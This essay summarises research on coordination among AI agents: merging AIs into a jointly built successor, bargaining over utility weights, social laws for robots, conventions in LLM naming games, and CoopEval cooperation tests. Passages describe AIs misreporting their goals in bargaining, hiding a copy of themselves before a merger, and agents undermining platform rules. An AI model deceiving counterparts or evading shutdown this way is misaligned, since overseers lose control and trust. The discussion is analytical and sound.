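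Dai argued that two AIs could merge without this permanent burden. They would build a third AI that tried to maximise a weighted average of their goals, and transfer all their information and physical assets to it. They would need to check the new AI only once, during construction, which Dai thought much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. He concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a single agent. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a jointly built AI in *If Anyone Builds It*, and the version in which it absorbs its makers is the same as Dai's proposal.

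A completed merger removes the commitment problem. Once A and B have shut down, A can't attack after losing a draw, and neither can exploit a later shift in power. The merger also removes the problem of indivisibility, because the successor could abide by a draw for the data centre, or use all of it for A's goal on some days and B's on others.

Private information remains an obstacle to merging, because A and B have to agree on the successor's goal before they build it. If B privately believes it has an even chance of winning a fight, it will ask for as much in a merger as in a treaty. The two might overcome this obstacle by inspecting each other, but inspection would also help them agree on a treaty.

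Dai also considered minds that can't merge but can rewrite themselves. Each member of a group could adopt the same combined goal, and a trusted third party could check that they all had. He noted that this process might stop with two large groups, because no outsider would be left to check an agreement between them.

People have nothing quite like this. Noble families arranged marriages to end damaging conflicts, but the heirs didn't always want what their parents had agreed to, and parents tend to hand over property as late as they can.

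A merged agent would not have to plan centrally. *Gaming the Future*, a book from the Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit, suggests that AIs sharing one utility function would repeat the failures of the Soviet economy. A 2022 post on the blog Bayesian Investor replies that parts of such a system could pursue the shared goal with competing strategies and models of the world. Companies that give employees shares come unusually close to having a single goal, and if anything they seem to plan less centrally than other companies, because they can trust their staff more.

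### Adding two goals together

The successor's utility function, which scores how much it wants each outcome, would be

*w* × *U*ₐ + (1 − *w*) × *U*ᵦ,

where *U*ₐ and *U*ᵦ are A's and B's utility functions and *w*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much A's wishes count.

The main reason to expect a merged goal to be a weighted sum of the parties' utilities is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for another. Critch and Russell (2017) explain in *Servant of Many Masters* that if the parties have the same beliefs about what each policy would lead to, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises such a sum, with weights that stay fixed.

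In their example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob, each of whom values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. With equal weights, two halves score 20 and a whole cake for either person scores 15, so the robot cuts the cake in half. If Alice's weight increases, the robot still cuts the cake in half until her weight passes 2/3, when giving her the whole cake scores more than 20.

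The reasoning behind the theorem is easiest to see on a graph where each policy is a point, with Alice's expected utility on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical axis. The robot can choose between any two policies by tossing a weighted coin, so it can reach every point on the line between them. The available points therefore form a convex shape, meaning one without dents. Pareto-optimal policies lie along its upper right edge. At any point on that edge, a straight line can touch the shape without cutting into it, and the slope of that line gives the weights.

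The weighted sum works less well for the data centre, because A and B value every part of it equally. The successor devotes the whole data centre to A's goal if *w* is above 0.5, and to B's if *w* is below 0.5. At 0.5, every split scores 5, so the successor has no reason to prefer the 9 and 1 that A and B might have agreed on. A and B would need to add a tie-breaking rule, or let the successor draw lots between their goals after both had handed over, since the loser of an earlier draw could still back out.

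Such agents may also have less to gain from compromise than Alice and Bob. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* makes this point about groups with linear preferences, which value each extra unit of resources as much as the last. A and B still avoid the losses from a fight, but they don't get the extra benefit that Alice and Bob get from sharing, because Alice and Bob value two half cakes at 40 in total and a whole one at 30.

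### Haggling over the weights

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. The parties can't just make them equal, because utilities have no common unit. If A multiplied all its utilities by 100, it would still make the same choices when acting alone, but its preferences would far outweigh B's in the sum.

The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution in 1950 that doesn't depend on the units used for each party's utility. It selects the outcome with the largest product of the two parties' gains over what each would get without an agreement. In the dispute over the data centre, A would get 8 and B would get 0 without an agreement. If A receives *x*, the product is (*x* − 8)(10 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is 9. Each side then gains 1. Multiplying A's utilities by 100 multiplies every product by 100, so the same outcome is chosen.

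Nash's solution rewards strength, including the ability to do harm. Suppose A finds a way to make a fight do 3 units of damage to B instead of 1, with no extra damage to itself. B now expects −2 from fighting, and the product becomes (*x* − 8)(12 − *x*). This is largest when A gets all 10, so B gains only by avoiding the fight. Forethought is concerned about threats of this kind. Some groups could commit to producing things that others consider bad unless they are paid, and much of the future's value could be lost if they carried out enough of these threats.

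Dai suggested that AIs with access to their own utility functions could use them as inputs to a formal bargaining solution such as Nash's. Each AI would then have a reason to misreport its goals or strength. If A pretended that it would lose nothing by fighting, it would appear to expect 9 from a fight, and Nash's solution would give it 9.5. The AIs would therefore need to check each other's goals and strength before merging, and also check the successor.

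They could also fail to agree because both tried to commit first. Suppose A rewrites its own code so that it can't accept less than 9.9. If B reads the new code, it does better to take 0.1 than to fight for 0. But B has the same reason to rewrite itself so that it can't accept less than 1.9. If both do this before either has read the other's new code, neither can back down and they fight. A's payoff stands first in each cell:

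| | B stays flexible | B commits to 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | 9, 1 | 8.1, 1.9 |
| **A commits to 9.9** | 9.9, 0.1 | 8, 0 |

This resembles the one-lane bridge, where each driver wants the other to back up. If neither AI can tell which of them will commit first, in one equilibrium each commits with probability 0.9, and they fight 81% of the time. Milder demands make fights less likely. If A's demand is 9.5 and B's is 1.5, each commits with probability 0.5 in the corresponding equilibrium, and they fight 25% of the time.

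Readable code makes an early commitment more believable, and so more tempting, but it can also make a refusal believable. Suppose both sides regard 9 for A as fair, and B adopts a visible policy of accepting a demand for 9.9 only half the time. Demanding 9.9 would bring A 8.95 on average, so A does slightly better by asking for 9. This works only if A reads the policy before committing itself and the two agree on what is fair.

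Dai thought that enforcing deals was usually a bigger problem than bargaining over them. For example, employees of a large company might all be better off if everyone stopped shirking and playing politics, but they have no way to enforce such an agreement. Enforcement may be the bigger problem in companies, where people have often settled pay and duties in advance. But two AIs planning a permanent merger would have more to bargain over, since they couldn't renegotiate later.

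### Parties with different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem requires the parties to have the same beliefs, and Critch and Russell examine what happens when they don't. Suppose Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Neither cares about the colour, but both would rather the robot gave Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green than split it evenly. Each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30, or 27, from this arrangement, compared with 20 from half a cake.

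Fixed weights can't produce this result. With roughly equal weights, the robot cuts the cake in half whatever its colour, and with very unequal weights, it gives the whole cake to the same person every time. Dai's 2008 version of merging, which averaged the two AIs' beliefs along with their goals, has the same defect.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, derived two rules that any Pareto-optimal machine must follow in such a case. It must use each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action would serve that party. It must also multiply each party's weight by the probability that party assigned to what the machine then observes. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, their weights become 0.5 × 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.1. Alice now has 90% of the total weight, which is above 2/3, so she gets the whole cake.

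Over time, this can leave one party with almost no weight. Suppose that each day A gives a probability of 0.6 to what happens, and B gives it 0.4. If their weights started equal, after ten days A would have about 98% and B about 2%. Both AIs would have accepted this arrangement beforehand, because each expected to be the better predictor. By the tenth day, B would badly want to leave, so the arrangement depends on B no longer existing as a separate AI that could.

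The result assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Two AIs that could share all their evidence might disagree much less, and the weights would then move less. When a reader raised Critch's result, Dai replied that AIs able to merge would use decision methods that merging would not change. He suspected that one existing theory already had this property, but he hadn't spent much time on the question.

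### Building the successor and handing over

Both AIs have to be sure that the successor will pursue the agreed goal. They could build it from scratch in a place they both monitor, which would make it harder for either to swap in another program. But if the successor is a neural network, watching its training would show them how it was trained, but not necessarily what goal it learned, so they would again face the difficulties of working out another AI's goals from its internals.

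The handover is risky too, since an AI that gives up its resources first has nothing to defend itself with if the other keeps its own. An early online discussion reduced this problem to a game that fits the exchange of parcels. Each player sends a program to a construction service that both trust, and the service builds one machine for each distinct program. A player can then let a machine act on its behalf. Suppose both players send the same program, which cooperates if both have handed over control and defects otherwise. If both hand over control, each gets 2. If the café owner keeps control of his parcel, the machine acting for the carpenter defects, so the café owner gets at most 1.

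It doesn't matter who hands over first in this game, because the machine acts only after it has both players' choices. But the game includes a trusted builder, which two powerful AIs might not have.

Without one, they could transfer their resources in small steps. If each starts with 5 and they take turns handing over 0.1, an AI that stops early is at most 0.1 ahead of the other. This doesn't work for things that can't change hands in pieces, such as the only password to a weapons system. It's also hard to prove that a program has shut down for good. An AI might hide a copy of itself before the merger, along with whatever it knows about the successor's weaknesses.

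### Whether AIs will have goals they can merge

The formula for a merged goal assumes that each AI has a utility function. Developers don't give a neural network a written utility function that governs all its behaviour. If such a network has goals, they may be spread across the same numbers that hold its knowledge and skills. The Bayesian Investor post predicts that merging will work less neatly than the ideal version, both for this reason and because AIs may deceive one another about their code and data.

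In the discussion of his 2019 post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai replied that he had offered combined utility functions only as an example. He thought AIs wouldn't have to write their goals down as formulas. Each could isolate the part of its network that evaluates outcomes, and the successor could optimise a weighted average of the two parts' outputs. But to choose the weights, the AIs would probably have to understand those parts, not just run them.

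Dai gave two further answers in the 2023 discussion *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* He thought that AIs that repeatedly improved themselves would probably end up with a utility function or some other stable record of their values, because it would protect them from manipulation and from gradual changes in what they wanted. He also thought that AIs without utility functions could negotiate a compromise between their values and build a successor that held the agreed values. Negotiation would let more kinds of AI merge, but it lacks the precision that made the original proposal attractive, since two AIs that agree to build something "fair to both" may mean different things by it.

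Dai also applied his argument about competition to the possibility that some AIs' goals are too entangled with the rest of their networks to separate. He saw no reason why other AIs couldn't be nearly as intelligent and have separable goals, which would let them merge and outcompete the AIs that couldn't.

How far this holds depends on what "nearly" means. If the entangled AIs lose 5% of their output to disputes and contracts, separable goals are an advantage only if they reduce an AI's output by less than that. Dai acknowledged that designers might have to trade coordination for something else they valued, though he didn't expect this without a specific reason. Ownership may be one such reason, because as long as companies choose how to build AIs, they are unlikely to want one that can transfer the company's computers to a successor it designed with a competitor's AI.

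The timing is also uncertain. The Bayesian Investor post considers this much cooperation unlikely among AIs of roughly human ability, because evolution strongly favoured people who could model other people, and designers will probably emphasise that skill less. This reasoning is weaker for language models, which learn from vast amounts of writing by people about other people. A better reason to expect delay is that a merger requires solving several difficult problems together, namely readable goals, agreement on how much weight each side's goals get, a successor that both sides can check and a safe handover. AIs may get better at some of these long before they can do them all, and until then they would remain separate agents whose cooperation depends on keeping promises. Dai, Critch and Russell, and Yudkowsky and Soares support the idea of merging with argument and mathematics, not with trials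 in which working AI systems gave up their separate goals.

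## Robots that follow traffic rules and agents that form conventions

AIs that remain separate can get in one another's way even if none of them tries to cheat. Two warehouse robots that meet head-on in an aisle need a rule about which way to move, just as the two drivers on the empty road do. A designer can build the rule in beforehand, or the robots can develop one by interacting.

### Traffic laws on a grid

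*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) discusses a plan to fill a building at Stanford University with about a hundred mobile robots, which members of the department would program individually. One programmer could take control of all the robots to prevent collisions, but would have to rewrite the programs whenever a robot joined or left. The robots could instead negotiate whenever two were about to collide, or get instructions from a central controller. In a crowded building, they might have to negotiate at every step or overload the controller with requests.

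Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed "social laws", which are restrictions on actions that designers build into every agent. For example, if all robots keep to the right of the path, they avoid head-on collisions without having to communicate.

They worked out the consequences of such laws on a grid with *n* rows and *n* columns, which could represent the aisles of a warehouse. At each step, a robot moves to a neighbouring point or stays where it is. Two robots collide if they are at the same point. Robots receive new destinations at random times.

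Even robots that can't sense one another can avoid every collision if the law makes them all move constantly around one fixed loop that passes through every point on the grid. The loop winds back and forth through the rows and returns up the last column, and no robot ever catches up with the one in front. However, on a grid of 100 by 100, a robot needs 9,999 moves to reach the point just behind it.

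Robots that can sense their immediate neighbours can do much better. Shoham and Tennenholtz designed a law for them that lays one-way streets over the grid, with neighbouring streets running in opposite directions. The first robot to reach a junction goes first, and if two arrive together, the one travelling up or down the grid has priority. Inside the blocks between the streets, each robot follows a prescribed route and makes a long stop at a set place to give the others time to finish.

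This law prevents all collisions and is fairly efficient, as long as the grid is large and the robots are few. A trip that takes *n* steps on an empty grid takes at most about 3*n* under the law. On long trips the robots use almost no extra energy, because they can switch off their engines while they wait. If 100 robots instead took turns to move, every trip would take about 100 times as long. Each robot's programmer can still decide where it goes and in what order.

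Better hardware can also reduce the need for coordination. If the first move after a stop takes only 1.5 times as long as an ordinary move, the designers can drop the long wait, and a trip takes about 1.5 times as long as on an empty grid. Shoham and Tennenholtz suggest that robots that accelerate quickly might be worth more than robots with sophisticated communication.

### What makes a social law useful

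A ban on all movement would prevent every collision, but it would also stop the robots from reaching their destinations. Shoham and Tennenholtz therefore define a useful law by what it lets agents achieve. The designer lists the situations an agent may need to move between, such as being at the loading bay and being at a certain shelf. A law is useful if, for every pair of these situations, an agent has a lawful plan that is certain to take it from one to the other, whatever the other agents lawfully do. A law can fail this test by being so loose that other agents can block the plan, or so strict that it bans moves the plan needs.

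Finding a useful law can be very hard. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means that a computer can check a proposed law quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. They showed that such a method would also solve the well-known logic puzzle of deciding whether a list of statements like "*x* or *y* or not *z*" can all be true at once. They turn each statement into a stage that an agent has to pass. To pass the stage for this example, the agent has to perform the action "*x*", "*y*" or "not *z*", and each action works only if the law bans its opposite. A law that lets the agent pass every stage has to ban one action from each opposing pair, and the actions it leaves available show how to make all the statements true.

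This is less discouraging in practice, because designers have to find the law only once, before the agents start work. The problem also becomes manageable if only a few laws apply to each part of an agent. For example, a robot's position may depend on traffic rules but not on a rule about closing windows. A designer can also see that keeping right is a good rule without searching through every alternative.

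Shoham and Tennenholtz measured success by whether agents reach their goals. Fernandez, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments*, extend the idea to agents that collect rewards and whose actions can have unpredictable results. Each agent plans as if the others stood still, which saves a lot of computing. Ten robots with five possible moves each have nearly 10 million combinations, but a robot that plans alone considers only its own five moves. Fernandez and colleagues then calculate α, the share of its expected reward that every agent is guaranteed to keep when all of them plan this way and obey the law.

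In the simplest example, two robots stand at opposite corners of a two-by-two grid, and each wants to reach the other's corner. Without a law, neither can be sure of avoiding a collision, so neither can count on any reward. If a law allows only clockwise moves, each robot reaches its destination and α is 1. A law that allowed only anticlockwise moves would work equally well, so somebody still has to choose between the two.

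Other choices involve a trade-off. A speed limit of 10 miles per hour would almost eliminate interference between self-driving cars, but each car would achieve little. Suppose a car alone on the road would score 4 under this limit and 10 under a looser one. If interference from other cars leaves it with all of the 4 but only 70% of the 10, it still does better under the looser limit, with 7. Another car might do better under the strict one. Fernandez and colleagues leave the designer to weigh the agents' interests against each other, as legislators do for people.

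### When an agent breaks the law

A social law does most of what human law does in the sale on credit. It supplies the rule and makes other agents' behaviour predictable, and the priority rule at junctions prevents disputes. It needs no punishment, because Shoham and Tennenholtz assumed that every agent obeys. They acknowledged that this assumption would be hard to relax, and asked how vulnerable a society of agents would be to rogue members.

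The fixed loop is extremely vulnerable because the robots on it can't sense one another. If one stops, whether it disobeyed the law or had a flat battery, the robot behind runs into it.

Some rules are also more tempting to break than others. A robot gains nothing by keeping left while all the others keep right. But under the law with one-way streets, an owner who cared only about speed might gain by removing the long wait from their robot's program. A company that owns all the robots can build in the wait, but competing owners would need some way to check each other's robots.

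Shi and Naumov (2025), in *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems*, consider agents that can disobey. In their example, three factories, A, B and C, must each dump waste into a river once every three days. The fish survive if two factories dump on the same day but die if all three do. A law could assign each factory its own day by banning it from dumping on the other two, which takes six bans. But three bans are enough to protect the fish if A is banned from dumping on day one, B on day two and C on day three.

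A single ban is enough if the aim is only to ensure that somebody is responsible when the fish die. Suppose the law forbids only A from dumping on day one. Either B or C can then protect the fish by dumping that day. If the fish die on day one, A has broken the law. If they die on another day, B and C are responsible, because either could have prevented it. The factories can still negotiate a more convenient schedule, and there is a safe choice if the talks fail.

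Finding the smallest set of bans is hard for both kinds of law, even when the agents act only once. Shi and Naumov show that it is closely related to a standard problem in computer science. Each disaster results from a combination of actions, so the law has to ban at least one action from every such combination. Known methods for that problem quickly find a set of bans reasonably close in size to the smallest.

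However, a designer who doesn't trust every agent has reason to choose a stricter law than the smallest set of bans that obedient agents would need. With three bans, one disobedient factory is enough to kill the fish, since the other two may lawfully dump on the same day. With six bans, only one factory may dump each day, so it takes two offenders to kill the fish. Fernandez and colleagues describe earlier research on "robust" systems of norms, which measures how many agents can disobey before a system stops working.

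### Rules that nobody designed

A group can also follow a rule that no designer chose. The philosopher David Lewis explained how in his 1969 book *Convention*. One of his examples is a telephone call that is cut off. If both people ring back, they find the line engaged, and if neither does, the conversation is over. It hardly matters who rings as long as only one does. If the original caller has usually rung back in the past, both expect that to happen again, and each does best by acting on that expectation.

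Lewis called such a pattern a convention. In his account, people follow a convention because each expects the others to follow it and prefers to follow it if they do. Precedent can establish a convention without a lawmaker.

Researchers use the naming game, in which agents have to agree on a name for something, to study how a group without precedents reaches a convention. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) describes the standard version, in which agents start with no words and meet in random pairs. In each pair, the speaker says a word it knows or invents one. If the hearer already knows the word, both agents forget their other words. The group ends up sharing one word, even though no agent sees the whole group.

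In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), language models played a version of this game. Each population had 24 agents running on the same model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of the same ten letters, which they saw in different random orders. Both gained 100 points if they picked the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents could see their last five interactions, but the instructions didn't mention a group or changing partners.

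The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama. Agents agreed on a shared letter with all four models, and did so by round 15 with all except Llama 2, the least advanced. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from 26 letters.

The agents' reactions to success and failure help explain this. In a simpler test of Llama 3.1 with only the letters Q and M, agents that matched their partner in the first interaction repeated their letter 99.4% of the time, and agents that failed to match switched 97.3% of the time. Once one letter becomes slightly more common, agents that use it match more often and keep it, while the others are more likely to switch to it.

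### A bias that appears only in a group

Groups settled on some letters more often than others, even when agents with no memory of earlier play had shown no clear preference. In the test with Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents picked M 50.8% of the time in their first interaction and 48.7% in their second, neither of which differed significantly from an even split. In their third interaction, they picked M 56.3% of the time.

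The bias came from how the model responded to its history. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 84.8% of the time. When the two letters were swapped throughout this history, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. Although Ashery and colleagues call the bias collective, each agent already had a tendency that could produce it. Testing an agent's first choice couldn't reveal that tendency, because the agent had no history to respond to yet. A developer who tests only single agents could therefore miss a preference that determines which rule a group adopts.

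Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly a group holds to its convention. After a group had settled on one of two letters, they introduced stubborn agents that always used the other. The share of stubborn agents needed to convert everyone else ranged from 2% (one agent in 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had settled on. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured letter without any stubborn agents. In a comparable experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%.

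A convention can therefore be self-enforcing and still be easy to overturn. This is harmless when agents are choosing letters, but someone trying to disrupt delivery robots might need to control only a few to change which side the whole fleet keeps to.

### Whether the models were repeating what they had read

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the conventions were spontaneous. They argue that the simulation's code makes agreement trivial because it narrows an agent's options to the last letter that worked. They also suspect that the models' training data described such experiments and that the models were reproducing the known result. When they showed 14 models the game's instructions, most identified it as a coordination game and identified repeating a successful move as the best strategy. Fewer predicted that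 the whole group would converge.

The original team answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025). They point out that different pairs initially agree on different letters, so the group would not reach agreement if agents rigidly repeated their first success. When the team asked models whether they were facing one player or a whole population, the models always answered one player, so they weren't following a remembered script about how groups converge. Such a script would also not explain why a few stubborn agents could overturn an established letter.

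The reply is persuasive about the group's behaviour, but it doesn't show that the models would coordinate as well if they hadn't been trained on text about coordination. This matters less for agents that have to work together than it does for social science. People also learn from others to stick with what works, and Barrie and Törnberg themselves mention research in which economics students were more likely than others to reach an equilibrium in coordination games. But the models' shared training limits how far the result applies to AIs that learned in very different ways.

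A later test supports the main finding but shows that giving every agent the names in the same order can exaggerate it. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran the naming game on 12 open-weight models, also with 24 agents and ten names. At first all agents saw the same order, so copies of a model tended to favour the same name from the start and could agree without adjusting to each other. When each agent saw its own random order, seven of eight models still reached a convention but took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long, and the eighth no longer did so reliably. Ashery and colleagues had already shuffled the list, so this problem doesn't affect their result.

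Bin Tareaf judged the formation of conventions to be the only robust finding in five social experiments. But one model stopped forming them when the agent's character was described in a table instead of a sentence. Group size can also matter. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) cites work by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia in which models agreed on an arbitrary choice between two options only in groups below a certain size, which varied by model. Those agents earned nothing for agreeing, unlike the ones Ashery and colleagues studied.

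Real groups of agents will often run on different models. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) mixed models from seven families and found that the stronger model's preferred name took over. All the models tend to repeat whatever is most common in their memory, but larger ones do so more firmly, so the others follow them. This doesn't matter when every name is equally good. But at a one-lane bridge, where each side wants the other to back up, the owner of the strongest model might get a rule that favored its own cars without anyone voting for it or even noticing.

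### Systems that anyone can join

The robots and the language models coordinated without courts, but they still needed shared rules. Their designers also controlled much more than the rules. Shoham and Tennenholtz could assume the robots would obey, and Ashery and colleagues wrote every agent's instructions and decided how it scored points. But in an open system such as an online marketplace, agents come from many owners, and the operator can't inspect or rewrite their programs.

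This led researchers to develop electronic institutions, software environments that regulate how agents deal with one another. The agents communicate through the institution's software, which can reject messages that break the rules. In an auction, for example, a bid that arrives after the close never reaches the auctioneer, so nobody has to punish the late bidder. But the software can't force a seller to ship the goods, so the institution has to monitor obligations like this and penalise breaches, perhaps by keeping a deposit or excluding the offender.

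Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, argue that agents scattered across the internet don't form a society unless they share rules, a way to settle conflicts and consequences for violations. They note that the agents in the experiment by Ashery and colleagues were otherwise identical and had no conflicting goals. An agent that serves one user's interests may ignore or undermine a platform's rules when those rules get in its way, in which case a convention isn't enough.

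A platform that publishes rules, judges complaints and penalises offenders has something close to human-style law, even if software does all of this. Its usual final penalty is exclusion, which has the same limits as the traders' boycott.

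## Language models offered repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

A convention works only while nobody gains by breaking it. In the one-off games of CoopEval, nearly all the language models that Tewolde and colleagues tested chose not to cooperate when they could gain by it. The researchers then changed the games in four ways that should make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish player. Two of these, repetition and reputation, rely on players reacting to one another's past behaviour, as ranchers and merchants do. The other two, mediators and contracts, rely on software that makes an agreement binding.

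### The players and the games

The players were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and much older GPT-4o, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and two versions of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasoned before answering and one that answered immediately. The instructions told each model to maximise its own total points. The instructions also labelled the moves A0 and A1 to make the models less likely to recall a familiar game, though in at least one case Gemini identified the game as "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma".

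The prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs as the exchange of parcels. In the public goods game, each of three players either keeps a point or puts it in a shared pot, which grows by half before the players divide it equally. A player who contributes a point gets only 0.5 of it back, so each player does better by keeping it. But each player gets 1.5 points if everyone contributes, compared with 1 if nobody does.

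In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. When both ask for 5, either could earn 6 by asking for 4 instead. Undercutting is also profitable when both ask for 4 or 3, so they end up at 2.

The trust game has an investor and a partner whose business multiplies any investment by four. The investor decides whether to put in more money, and the partner decides whether to share the proceeds. They get 10 each if she invests and he shares, but if he keeps everything, he gets 20 and she gets nothing. If she expects him to keep everything, she doesn't invest, and both end up with 4.

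### How each mechanism works

With repetition, the same players have a 0.8 probability of meeting again after each round, and they can see what everyone did in the last three rounds. That probability is well above the 0.5 needed for honest trade between the carpenter and the café owner.

With reputation, the chance of another round is the same, but players get a new, randomly chosen partner each round. In the simpler version, a player sees how the partner's recent rounds went. In the fuller version, it also sees the earlier records of the partner's past partners, and of their partners in turn.

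A mediator is a third party that players may let decide for them, following a publicly known plan. A good plan for the prisoner's dilemma is to cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. Suppose the café owner delegates. The carpenter gets 2 if she delegates too, but at most 1 if she plays for herself, because the mediator then defects on his behalf. If he doesn't delegate, the mediator defects for her, which is what she would have chosen anyway. So she never does worse by delegating. The plan matters because a mediator that cooperated even when only one player delegated would let the other defect and get 3.

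A contract sets payments between the players based on their moves, and takes effect only if everyone signs. Suppose a defector has to pay the other player 2. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 1 instead of 3. Against a defector, cooperating earns 2, while defecting still earns 1 because the two payments cancel out. Cooperating is now better in both cases. Any payment above 1 has this effect, just as any fine above 1 did when a court caught every defector.

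The models designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each player proposed one, then voted for every proposal it approved of. The proposal with the most votes won, and ties were broken at random. The players then decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator or sign the winning contract.

### What the models achieved

Tewolde and colleagues ran every combination of models three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions. They converted the payoffs to a scale on which 0 is the result when everyone defects and 1 is the result when everyone cooperates. The figures for single games below apply the same conversion to their average payoffs:

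| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | Average | After replicator dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Repetition** | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Reputation, simpler** | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| **Reputation, fuller** | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| **Mediator** | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
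| **Contract** | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column shows what happens when users gradually abandon models that earn less than average. Without a mechanism, the outcome gets slightly worse, because users abandon the more cooperative GPT-4o. With repetition, mediators or contracts, the result is almost full cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues couldn't run the same calculation for reputation, where partners change every round.

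The rise to almost 1 shows that cooperation can survive competition for points once a mechanism is in place. But it comes from a simulation in which users choose among six models over a thousand steps. The averages before selection better indicate what happens when different models first interact.

Before selection, contracts did better than mediators, mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was its best move, then picked an action at random to "stay unpredictable". Once selection had removed the weaker models, the two mechanisms did equally well. Weak proposals mattered less than failures to delegate, since one good proposal was often enough for the whole group.

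Deals can also be unequal even when the average score is high, because a contract moves points between players. Under contracts, the Gemini version without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have got from universal cooperation, while Claude averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in these games. Claude's results varied widely between repeats, so they don't show how much a typical contract would disadvantage it.

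The researchers also had GPT-5.2 classify the reasons that models gave for their choices. The models most often cited maximising their own payoff and playing an equilibrium strategy, and hardly ever cited concern for equality or social norms. Stated reasons may not be the real causes of a model's choice, and the instructions had asked for self-interest. Still, the reasons fit the behaviour, since most of the cooperation disappeared without the mechanisms.

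### Why reputation did worst

In theory, reputation should have done much better. Tewolde and colleagues proved that mediators, contracts, repetition and the fuller form of reputation can all support full cooperation in a subgame perfect equilibrium, as long as games with rounds are likely enough to continue after each one. In such an equilibrium, no player gains by changing strategy at any point, even one reached only if someone cheats, so cooperation can't depend on threats that a player wouldn't want to carry out.

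Under the simpler form of reputation, full cooperation is only a Nash equilibrium, so it can depend on threats that players would have no reason to carry out. Suppose the carpenter meets a known cheat and punishes him by giving him an empty box. Her next partner can see that she defected but not what the cheat had done before, and may take her for a cheat too, so she has a reason not to punish him. With the fuller record, her next partner can see from the cheat's history that he deserved it.

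The stronger result requires records that go back to the first round. For histories cut off after a few rounds, like those in the experiment, Tewolde and colleagues proved only the weaker result, even for repetition. Everyone defecting also remains an equilibrium under every mechanism.

The models' behaviour explains more than the theory does. Under the reputation mechanism, they defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. But they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, so a model had less reason to build a good record. In the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, the models other than Gemini defected at least half the time in the first round. Because partners kept changing, a few early defectors could make the game worse for many others.

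The fuller record did not help. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models may share a limitation of people, who often judge reputations by simpler rules that ignore partners' partners. The record's wording may also have contributed, since it nests one player's history inside another's, several levels deep. In the prisoner's dilemma, models with reputations tended to cooperate more when they saw fewer past rounds. Tewolde and colleagues think this may be because language models handle long histories badly.

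The evidence that information about partners' partners does harm is weak, though. The gap between 0.32 and 0.23 is no larger than the margin of error on either figure. With only two rounds of history in the prisoner's dilemma, the fuller record did slightly better, at 0.54 against 0.49. Models with reputations also tended to cooperate more when another round was less likely, which is the opposite of what a player who valued its reputation would do.

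### Gossip in place of records

Reputation can work better when agents share their opinions of partners. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied agents that took turns giving and receiving favours and never met the same partner twice. After each meeting, the recipient sent everyone a message about the giver in one of five tones, expressing different degrees of approval or criticism.

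Gossip can support cooperation here if the weight agents give the next round, relative to the present one, is at least the giver's loss from a favour divided by the recipient's gain. If the sender loses 1 by filling a parcel and the other side gains 2, the threshold is 0.5, the same as in repeated trade. A known last round undoes cooperation here too.

Across eight models, gossip consistently increased cooperation. Agents identified persistent cheats and stopped helping them, and they checked gossip against their own experience, which gave them some protection against lies. Reasoning models cooperated only when a good reputation would benefit them, while ordinary chat models often cooperated even when it didn't benefit them.

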